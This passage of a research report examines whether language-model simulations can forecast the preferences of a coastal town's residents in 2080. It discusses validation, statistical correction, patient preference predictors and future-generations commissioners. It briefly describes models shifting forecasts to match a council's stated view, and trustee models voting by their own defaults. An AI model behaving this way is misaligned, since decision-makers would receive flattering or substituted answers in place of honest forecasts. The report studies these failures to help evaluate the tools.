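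The model has to forecast answers to a survey question as it is worded in 2080, so its forecast may rightly change with the wording. Arrow and colleagues mention that fewer people agree with "forbidding" something than with "not allowing" it, although the two mean the same thing.

The researcher can test for sycophancy with three prompts, one saying that the council favours the wall, one saying that the council opposes it, and one leaving out the council's views. If the forecasts are 84%, 57% and 71%, they depend heavily on the council's stated view. The researcher can test the effect of stakes in the same way, by calling the question a classroom exercise in one prompt and saying in another that councillors will vote on the result tomorrow.

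### What the tests assume about future people

The checks on the council's wording test only how the model responds to its instructions, so they require no assumptions about the residents of 2080. The cost test requires assuming that residents will have limited money and other uses for it, which seems safe.

The harm and scope tests assume that residents will see the wall as good and more of it as better. Carson gives a counterexample in which people welcome a modest increase in the number of wolves but dislike a large one. The residents of 2080 might want a wall if the sea rises by half a metre and help moving inland if it rises by two. Support for the wall would then fall as the harm grew, and a simulation's prediction of this would be reasonable. Researchers should write down such exceptions before they see the results, or they could excuse almost any failure afterwards.

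Alexander and Kling's test with a distant watershed makes a stronger assumption, that people care most about their own surroundings. Residents who have moved three times because of floods may feel no such attachment, and some people already believe that a flooded stranger matters as much as a flooded neighbour. If that view became common by 2080, a model that correctly predicted it would fail the test. The council wants a simulation partly to learn about such changes, so it shouldn't reject one for failing this test. The adding-up test also assumes too much. According to Johnston and colleagues, it depends on assumptions about preferences beyond the basic rules of consistent choice, and people often fail it when they buy ordinary goods.

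Arrow and colleagues defended the use of rationality by saying that nobody yet knew how to reason about values without assuming some of it. This is a good reason to require consistency from a model that advises the council, but a weaker reason to require it from a forecast of what people will say, because people are often inconsistent. The council could ask separate groups of today's residents the same scope questions, and reject the simulation only if it ignores scope much more than they do.

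### Coherent answers at the wrong level

A bad failure on one of the safer tests is enough to disqualify a simulation for the question at hand. If Model A gives about 86% whatever happens to the sea, the council can ignore its forecast without knowing anything about opinion in 2080. The test requires few resources, and it would have ruled out two of the six models on the water survey.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because a crude rule can pass. An adviser could always accept a tax of up to 1.5% of income if a plan covers the family's home, and up to 0.6% if it doesn't. Under this rule, support falls as the tax rises, willingness to pay rises with income, the distant watershed is worth less than the family's own, and a plan is never worth less than a smaller plan inside it. The adviser would pass every theoretical test in the study without reading what the plan would do to the water. At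 an income of $75,000, the rule gives $1,125 for the family's own watershed and $450 for the other, close to Claude Sonnet 5's $1,155 and $462. The model cannot have used only this rule, since its values also varied with the type of improvement. But Alexander and Kling acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a learned rule of thumb from real weighing of the scenario. Models may also have learned from the economics literature which answers pass the tests.

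The tests also can't detect values that are all too high by the same factor. Each test checks whether one value is at least as large as another, and multiplying every value by six doesn't change their order. The adding-up test would also give the same result, because both sides of the sum would grow sixfold.

The council needs to know how much residents would pay as well as how they rank the options, because it has to compare that amount with the cost of the wall. Suppose the one-level improvement to the family's own watershed cost $800 a year. The human average of $316 would count against it, while Claude Sonnet 5's $1,155 and GPT-5.6 Terra's $1,623 would count in its favour. Both models passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score.

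## Does success with past or living people carry over to people not yet born?

Alexander and Kling needed real households' votes on the same plans to tell that the newest models put too high a price on clean water. No one can survey the residents of 2080, but the council could check its model against people who can answer now, and rely on it for 2080 if it predicts their answers well. This strategy is called validate-then-simulate, and Kozlowski and Evans suggest extending it to past and future attitudes.

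Researchers who follow this strategy use the model's answers without adjusting them, but Hullman and colleagues show that some go further beyond the cases they tested than others. Some change only a detail of a tested situation, such as the number of rounds in a game. Others find that a model behaves like people in a few trust games and propose using it to study human trust in general. Moving from living people to the residents of 2080 is a bigger step than either, because the people, their circumstances and perhaps the meaning of the question all change at once.

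### The best results with living people

The most detailed simulations of individuals come from the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Its simulations scored 85% relative to people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations built only from demographic details scored about 70% on the same scale.

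Park and colleagues have since revised the study and rerun the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column shows each score divided by the people's own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
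| Model given demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A relative score of 85% is less impressive because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. But the interviews clearly helped, and the model did not need the full transcripts. With a random 80% of each one removed, the simulations still matched 67.1% of answers.

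The council can give the model only a description of a resident of 2080, such as a forty-year-old woman living in the town. With descriptions like that, the simulations did barely better than guessing the most common answer. The council can't know the most common answer for 2080 either, because finding it requires a survey of people living then.

The interviews also did not improve predictions of what people did in games played for real money. Simulations given interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everybody would have missed by 0.28. This result matters for a question about a wall that residents have to pay for.

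Choices between whole lives are closer to what the council wants to know. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers started from 28 stories and varied the income, age at death, year of birth, health and hardship at work in each. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and collected its choices before publishing any human results, so the model could not have learned those results in training.

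Two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first. Agreement was limited partly because people are inconsistent, and they repeated their own choice only 74% of the time four weeks later. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the model picked the story most people truly preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs, with a standard error of about 12 points.

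The model was less accurate about how much people value one thing relative to another. When it answered immediately, its answers implied a value for a longer life, relative to income, about 45% higher than people's. When it reasoned first, the implied value was more than twice the human figure.

Two results from Abdel Haq and colleagues make it doubtful that their suggestion, that models could extend this kind of research to populations that are costly or impossible to survey, holds for people in 2080. First, giving the model a respondent's age, sex, family situation and general attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. It seems to have learned what Americans typically want, but a forecast for 2080 depends on how wants differ between people in different circumstances. Second, the people in the stories were born between about 1910 and 1959, and respondents' preferences between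 earlier and later births were too noisy to compare with the model's. The study therefore can't show whether the model can predict what people value about living in another period.

Models have transferred well to new questions among living people. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned several open models on answers to 3,229 Pew Research Center questions, then tested them on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For their largest model, the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers fell from 0.160 with the best ordinary prompt to 0.096 after fine-tuning. Predicting that all answers are equally common would give 0.208, and a fresh sample of the real respondents would give about 0.033. Fine-tuning also helped with groups of Americans whose answers the models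 had not seen, but those groups were living at the same time as the groups used in training.

### Why a good match can mislead

Hullman and colleagues think a good match cannot rule out systematic error elsewhere, partly because errors can cancel out in the test but not in use. Suppose the council checks its model on ten coastal towns, half of which have flooded. The model overstates support for a wall by 10 points in the flooded towns and understates it by 10 points in the dry ones, so its average error is zero. If the council's town floods most winters by 2080, the forecast will be 10 points too high. A comparison between a flooded and a dry future will be off by 20 points.

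Errors like these can substantially distort results even when they are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When the researchers used its labels to estimate a relationship between two variables, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

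Jens Ludwig and colleagues set out two conditions for using a model's answers directly in place of people's. The model must not have been trained on the test cases, and its errors must not bias the researcher's estimate. No model has been trained on answers from 2080, so the forecast itself meets the first condition, although tests on past generations can fail it if those generations' answers are in the training data. To confirm the second condition, a researcher needs real answers from the population in question, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary.

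Language models can match human results in some published experiments and not in others. Across 156 studies in psychology and management, they reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%, so a researcher who had tested only neutral topics would have expected much better results on the sensitive ones.

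A researcher can soundly generalise from a test by listing every situation of interest, such as every combination of players and payments in a game, and testing a random sample of them on people. The model's score on that sample is a fair estimate of its score on the whole list. The council could do this for coastal towns today, but it cannot sample situations from 2080.

### Correcting the model with real answers

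The statistical correction that Hullman and colleagues prefer does not require the model to be accurate. In its simplest form, the researcher adds the average gap between real and simulated answers to the model's own average:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first part is the average of the model's answers *f(x̃)* over a large number *N* of cases. The second part uses a smaller labelled sample of *n* people for whom the researcher has both a real answer *y* and a simulated answer *f(x)*.

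Suppose the council wants to know what today's residents think. The model answers for 10,000 of them, and 74% of its answers favour the wall. The council also surveys 200 randomly chosen residents, of whom 52% favour it. The model's figure for the same 200 people is 73%. The average gap is 52 − 73 = −21 points, so the corrected estimate is 74 − 21 = 53%. This is one point higher than the survey result because the model's answers suggest the 200 were slightly less keen on the wall than the whole town.

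If researchers repeated this many times, the corrected estimates would be right on average, however bad the model was, because each sample measures the model's error. A bad model only makes the estimates less precise, and researchers can limit this by giving the model's answers less weight when they predict the real ones poorly.

The gains in precision have been modest so far, even for living people. David Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. Nearly all of the information therefore came from the human decisions.

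In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) learned to convert a model's percentages into the real ones on some survey questions, then applied the conversion to different questions. One to ten sets of real answers could be enough for this correction. The match improved by 16.3% on average but became worse for some social groups, so the correction may still harm the estimate for the group the council cares about.

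The labelled sample for the residents of 2080 is empty, so *n* = 0 and the second part of the formula is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The council can calculate only the first part, which is the model's uncorrected forecast.

Reweighting doesn't solve the problem. When a sample contains too few young people, pollsters can count each one more heavily, and the council could likewise weight today's residents to match the ages and incomes it expects in 2080. That would adjust for age and income, but not for the effect of growing up behind a wall, because none of today's residents did.

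### Borrowing the gap from earlier generations

The council could instead estimate the model's error on generations that pollsters have already surveyed, and assume that the error will be the same for 2080:

forecast for 2080 = model's figure for 2080 + average gap for earlier generations

Correcting a forecast for past average error can make it worse. In Ghenis's 16-question test, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's forecasts for 2024 were 4.4 points too low on average. GPT-4o forecast that 69% of Americans would see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, and adding 4.4 points gives 73.4%. The survey found 54.7%, so the correction would have increased the error from 14.3 points to 18.7. This example combines two models and two lengths of forecast, so it is not a fair test of the method.

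But adding the average gap of 4.4 points helps only a little, even on the 16 original forecasts it was calculated from. It lowers their average miss from 6.4 points to 5.6 and makes seven of them worse. The errors ranged from 14 points too low to 6 points too high, so the council can't tell from the average whether the forecast for its own question will be too low or too high.

Zerhoudi's correction for bias in six models worked better, but it relied on real answers to the same question from other countries. The council would need real answers to the wall question from several past generations to estimate the model's error for each. Few pollsters have asked such a question for long enough.

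### What the transfer assumes

The first assumption is that values will change for reasons similar to those in the past. Ghenis cites research on backlash, in which progress for one group mobilises its opponents. A gap measured while acceptance of same-sex relations was rising steadily would point in the wrong direction once a backlash began. Similarly, a model's errors about people who heard of sea-level rise on the news may be a poor guide to its errors about people whose homes have flooded.

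Models can also be out of date about how opinions vary with circumstances. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compares the cultural tastes of simulated and real people and finds that the simulations reproduce links between social class and taste that no longer hold. A model with this fault would probably also misjudge how opinions differ by income among the residents of 2080.

The questions also have to be similar. Kim and Lee's system did much worse when it had no past answers to a question, and a question about retreating from the coast may have even less in common with past surveys. Researchers can test on living people whether success carries over to new questions. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models a person's answers to one set of questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's answers to entirely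 different ones. This test is stricter than comparing overall percentages, which a model can match without predicting individuals' answers correctly.

Finally, the error has to grow with time in a predictable way. Ghenis's average error was 6.4 points over a 14-year gap, and the wait until 2080 is about four times as long. If opinion wanders at random, the error grows roughly with the square root of time and would reach about 13 points. If the model understates a steady trend by the same amount each year, the error grows in proportion to time and would reach about 26 points. The 14-year result fits both rules, and neither would hold if opinion suddenly reversed.

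### Why history offers few independent tests

The General Social Survey has asked thousands of questions and the World Values Survey has covered dozens of countries, but many of these cases give the same information about a model's error. In Ghenis's test, 11 of the 16 forecasts understated the liberal or trusting answer. One broad shift in American opinion could account for most of those errors, in which case the test is closer to one independent case than to 16. By the formula for the effective number of models, 16 questions whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would count as about three independent ones.

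Forty countries also provide far fewer than forty separate tests. Nearly all the countries Daryani and colleagues studied moved in the same direction, and television, contraception and the internet reached many of them within a few decades of each other.

Time is even scarcer. The council's forecast runs 54 years, from 2026 to 2080, while the General Social Survey covers only 52, from 1972 to 2024. The survey is therefore too short to test a forecast as long as the council's, and it has room for only three separate 17-year tests. Starting a new test every year would produce many more results, but they would overlap heavily. For example, 1980 to 1997 and 1981 to 1998 share 16 of their 17 years. Interviewing more people in each survey wouldn't help either, because they all lived through the same events.

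Passing all three 17-year tests would be weak evidence that a method is reliable, even if the tests were independent. A method that fails each test 63% of the time would still pass all three about once in 20 attempts, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

### Testing one horizon at a time

Optimists can reply that researchers can work from living people toward 2080 in stages. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports that Anthis accepts that simulations transfer poorly to new settings but remains optimistic about them. Researchers can measure transfer over longer and longer periods. They would use the errors at one horizon to predict the errors at the next, write the prediction down, and then compare it with the survey results.

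Suppose the average error is 4 points at five years. If errors grow with the square root of time, the average should be about 5.7 points at ten years and 8 at twenty. If the researcher finds 6 points at ten years and 15 at twenty, the rule worked at ten years but failed at twenty. The council would then know roughly how far ahead it can use the rule. These two tests are much better evidence than a single good score, because the rule could have failed either one.

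In a blog post, Jessica Hullman makes a similar proposal for simulations in general, which is to run many tests of generalisation and avoid using a model far beyond the situations in which it has done well. She adds that only heuristic methods are available for entirely new situations.

Researchers could start now with the small models that have yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, which would allow tests at horizons from one year to more than twenty. In the longest tests, they should score adults born after the forecast date separately.

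Step-by-step tests at five, ten and twenty years would not be independent of one another, because they would cover many of the same events. They would also take years, while developers replace models within months, and the errors change with the models. Park and colleagues found that in simulations based on demographic details, the older GPT-4o showed little of the artificial uniformity they measured in Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers would therefore have to test a fixed procedure for choosing, prompting and correcting a model, and show that it keeps working when the model changes.

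If the council began such a series with forecasts made in 2026, the twenty-year results would arrive in 2046, 34 years before 2080. They would be the first in the series to include adults born after the forecasts.

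## When has a predicted preference been accepted for someone who cannot be asked?

Hospitals regularly act on preferences that nobody can confirm. A patient in a coma cannot say whether she wants a ventilator, and her doctors cannot wait for a reliable way to find out. Most US states direct them to a stand-in, usually a close relative, who should make the decision the patient would have made, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, the usual alternative is to decide based on her best interests.

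Substituted judgment combines a factual question with a moral claim, as Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) explain in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the claim is that others should do what she would decide. A council that wanted to treat its forecast for 2080 the same way would need to answer the question and justify the claim.

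### How often relatives guess correctly

To test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes, researchers ask a patient who can still answer whether she would want, for example, resuscitation after a stroke had left her in a coma. They separately ask her relative to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins such as relatives. The stand-ins predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them herself, or if the two had already discussed her wishes.

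Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 68% is better than chance. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) compared relatives' predictions with a rule about Americans in general that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave relatives no measurable advantage. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier.

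Relatives may be relying on their own wishes when they predict a patient's. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants mostly expected their partners to make the same choices they did.

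People also don't always follow a wish when they know it. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports on a survey in which 5,965 people judged invented cases of seriously ill older adults. When a patient had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, respondents recommended it in 66.3% of cases without dementia but only 41.0% of cases with it. Councillors could likewise receive a perfect forecast of what people will want in 2080 and reject it because they thought they knew better.

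### From survey data to a model of one patient

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people like the patient to estimate what she would want.

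Rid and Wendler later co-authored *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a personalised version built on a language model. It suggests fine-tuning the model on the patient's own emails, health records, blog posts or interviews. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how much say she would want her family to have, and how firmly she held these views.

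*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, is the best-documented test so far. It used ordinary machine learning on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used more personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a personalised predictor could soon overcome the weaknesses of language models.

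In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients built from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice involved trade-offs between survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the next 20. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five example answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Synthetic patients may be more consistent than the people they imitate, so real patients could be harder to predict.

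The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports a much higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page doesn't give the number of participants or how often a simple rule would have agreed with them. It also doesn't state whether participants chose before seeing the prototype's suggestion, which matters because people may go along with a suggestion that sounds reasonable.

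All of these tests used people who could answer, or data derived from them. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a researcher, Ahmad, who plans to use data from patients at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. He eventually aims to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are now.

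Checking predictions only with survivors can distort a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 100 patients want treatment and 40 do not. Doctors follow its predictions, every treated patient recovers, and the untreated patients die. If 54 of the 60 survivors confirm that they wanted treatment, the model appears to be 90% accurate. But if 20 of the 40 who died also wanted it, the true accuracy is 74%, and nobody will discover those 20 errors. As with the sea wall, the decision determines which predictions anyone can check.

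### Objections about autonomy and groups

Many critics of the 2014 proposal would object even if its predictions were accurate. They argue that respecting a patient means basing decisions on her own reasons, not on other people's survey answers. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* argues that doctors can fail a patient either by giving a treatment she would have refused or by making the right choice on grounds she would reject. It also compares such predictions to "naked statistical evidence", which courts do not accept as sufficient proof. For example, a court would not hold a bus company liable for an accident just because it ran 80% of the buses in town.

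The personalised version partly answers this objection. A model trained on a patient's own writing could point to an old email in which he said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke, and his family could then judge whether the email was relevant. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a defence of the proposal, argues that critics expect a certainty from the predictor that relatives cannot offer either. It recommends that researchers compare all the available methods and use the best alongside relatives and doctors. Shalowitz and colleagues also suggest letting people state in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them, which would address much of the worry about consent.

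Predictions based on group data can also reflect past injustice. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on these orders could mistake a reaction to bad care for a lasting preference for more treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues defend group data by arguing that their method uses only characteristics that predict preferences and doesn't assume that everyone in a group agrees. This answers the objection that the method stereotypes patients, but a characteristic can predict preferences well even when those preferences come from mistrust.

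*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a family hardly needs the personalised version to interpret clear evidence of a patient's wishes, and that without such evidence the model has little to work with beyond what other people want. Defenders can reply that most patients fall in between, having left scattered remarks that no relative has read in full. That reply does not apply to people who do not yet exist, because they have left no remarks.

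### Patients, children and people not yet born

Young children are the closest medical comparison to future people, because they have few settled wishes about treatment for anyone to reconstruct.

| | Adult who has lost capacity | Young child | Resident of 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past wishes | Yes, sometimes in writing | Few, and likely to change | None |
| Similar people to ask | Adults who can still answer | Adults who faced the same illness as children | Nobody who has lived in that time |
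| Later confirmation | From those who recover | From those who grow up | From whoever lives in the town by then |
| Advance permission to use a predictor | The patient can give it | The child cannot give it | Nobody can give it |

The first row matters most for the moral claim. Relatives follow an unconscious patient's wishes out of respect for the choices she made, or could have made, while she was able. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predictions of what a child will want in future cannot support this kind of substituted judgment, though they allow them a smaller role as evidence about the child's best interests. The same reasoning applies with more force to people who have never had a wish, so even a very good forecast of what residents will want in 2080 could not count as their consent to the wall.

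Wilkinson and colleagues base their main example on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and at 18 said she was glad she had. A correct prediction of that view would have been some reason to encourage the operation when she first refused. But if she had kept refusing, she would probably have died before anyone could ask her at 18. A prediction can also influence a child who hears it, as a published forecast can influence the people of the town.

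Adults' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. A patient who recovers may therefore give a different answer from the one she would have given before her illness. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the answers of people who are close to losing capacity, so that their preferences have little time to change. No similar comparison is possible for people in 2080 who have not yet been born.

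The council's task is easier in one respect, though. It needs to know only what share of residents will want the wall, whereas doctors need to know what one woman wants, and a prediction based on others may be wrong about her. Group statistics are therefore the right kind of evidence for the council, and individual errors can cancel out. If a model wrongly classifies 160 of 1,000 residents as supporters and another 160 as opponents, it is right about only 68% of people but exactly right about the number of supporters. Conversely, a rule that predicts the most common answer for everyone may be right about most people and badly wrong about the number of supporters.

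### Repeating wishes or judging interests

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who use their own judgment about what is good for their constituents. A relative deciding for a patient who cannot be asked acts as a delegate under substituted judgment and as a trustee under the best-interests standard. A simulated resident of 2080 is usually presented as a delegate, although no constituents have given it instructions.

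*From Delegates to Trustees* shows how much this choice can affect a model's votes. The researchers had four models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. When a trustee model scored the options in five-year steps, the researchers added up the scores with a discount factor δ:

U = Σ δᵗ uₜ

Here *u* is the score for a period and *t* runs from 0 to 5. The vote goes to the option with the higher total. Suppose a model scores building the wall at 40, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and not building it at 60, 60, 50, 50, 40 and 30. If δ is 1, so that all periods count equally, the wall wins by 340 to 290. If δ is 0.5, it loses by about 87 to 112. The scores are the same in both cases, so whoever sets δ determines the result.

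When the models gave more weight to the long term, their votes generally moved closer to expert opinion on questions that experts largely agree about. On contested questions, the models' votes moved towards the positions they took when not representing anyone. GPT-4o voted for more immigration on behalf of 66% of the invented voters as a delegate and 98% as a trustee. The models also disagreed with each other as trustees. On raising tariffs, Claude Sonnet voted yes for 99% of the voters and GPT-4o mini for 3%, although as delegates they had voted yes for 63% and 64%.

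A decision about a sea wall involves both kinds of question. Engineers largely agree about what half a metre of extra water would do to the harbour, but experts don't agree on whether keeping a street dry is worth losing a beach. A trustee model might summarise the engineering reasonably well, but its answer about the beach could simply be its developer's defaults, presented as the preference of the people of 2080.

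### Evidence for four different uses

Simulated preferences need the least validation when they are used to prompt ideas. The council asks simulated residents what might annoy them about the wall, and one mentions that it blocks the view from the care home. Anyone can check this on a map, so the model needs no record of accurate forecasts. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that policy simulations should generally be used this way. She thinks a chat-like format encourages officials to treat a simulation as a reliable forecast, when they would learn more by changing the conditions many times and seeing what makes a difference. She doesn't test this argument, and she accepts that exploring can also produce false confidence.

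Even exploratory use of a simulation requires some evidence. The answers have to vary when the scenario changes, and the simulated residents have to differ from one another, which many models do poorly. The council could check whether the simulation produces any valid points that wouldn't come up in an afternoon with local residents. If it doesn't, the money would be better spent on the afternoon.

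A more demanding use is to inform a deliberation by giving councillors the 80% figure alongside the engineers' report. Shalowitz and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which doctors and relatives see a prediction but relatives still decide. Councillors can check a claim about the view but not a percentage, so the method needs a record of predictions for past generations, with honest ranges. Without a forecast, councillors would rely on their own guesses, so researchers could apply Earp and colleagues' comparative standard by having councillors and the model predict the same past survey results and comparing their accuracy. This would set a lower bar for the model, as comparison with relatives does in medicine, but beating the councillors on past surveys would still leave open whether the model can predict preferences in 2080.

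Giving a simulated resident a seat in an assembly goes further, since it can then answer questions, press an argument and influence what others say. The council would need to know that the simulation's position stays stable under different wordings and doesn't drift towards the views of whoever spoke last. Researchers would also have to compare an assembly that includes the simulation with one in which living people speak for later residents, as in Future Design. Giving the simulation a seat also implies that it represents someone, which a good forecasting record cannot establish, just as predicting elections fairly well doesn't entitle pollsters to seats in parliament.

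When a simulation casts a vote, no one is in a position to correct it. If a council of fifteen splits seven to seven and the last member is a model, its forecast decides whether the town builds. The accuracy required depends on how close opinion is. Even the lower estimate based on Ghenis's test put the typical error by 2080 at about 13 points. With an error of that size, a forecast of 80% support would still be right about the majority, but a forecast of 60% might not be. Neither figure would give the model a right to vote, because the residents of 2080 cannot sign a document letting a predictor decide for them, as a living adult can.

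### Offices that speak for future generations

Some governments have given a person the job of speaking for the future without asking for proof that the person can predict it. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner through a 2015 act of its assembly, who must protect the ability of future generations to meet their needs and make public bodies take more account of long-term effects. The commissioner can give advice, review how a public body makes decisions and publish recommendations, but has no veto or vote. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting the same aim.

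The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales acts as a trustee with tight limits, and the role concerns needs far more than tastes. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway relief road near Newport for reasons that people could dispute at the time, such as whether the money would do more good in public transport. The First Minister rejected the road in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. Neither the objection nor the decision required a prediction of what drivers in 2060 would say about the road.

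The commissioner's authority comes from the law, from a public appointment and from having to defend each recommendation publicly. Legislatures can take such authority away. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006 and then let the post lapse, and Hungary merged its commissioner's post into a general ombudsman's office after about four years.

A legislature could in principle give a language model a similar post without requiring a forecasting record, since it requires none of a commissioner. But the legislature could not question the model about its motives or hold it responsible for bad advice, and the model's recommendations might change whenever its developer released a new version. It would be simpler for a commissioner's staff to use simulated residents to look for objections to a plan, which the commissioner could check before raising the sound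 ones under their own name.
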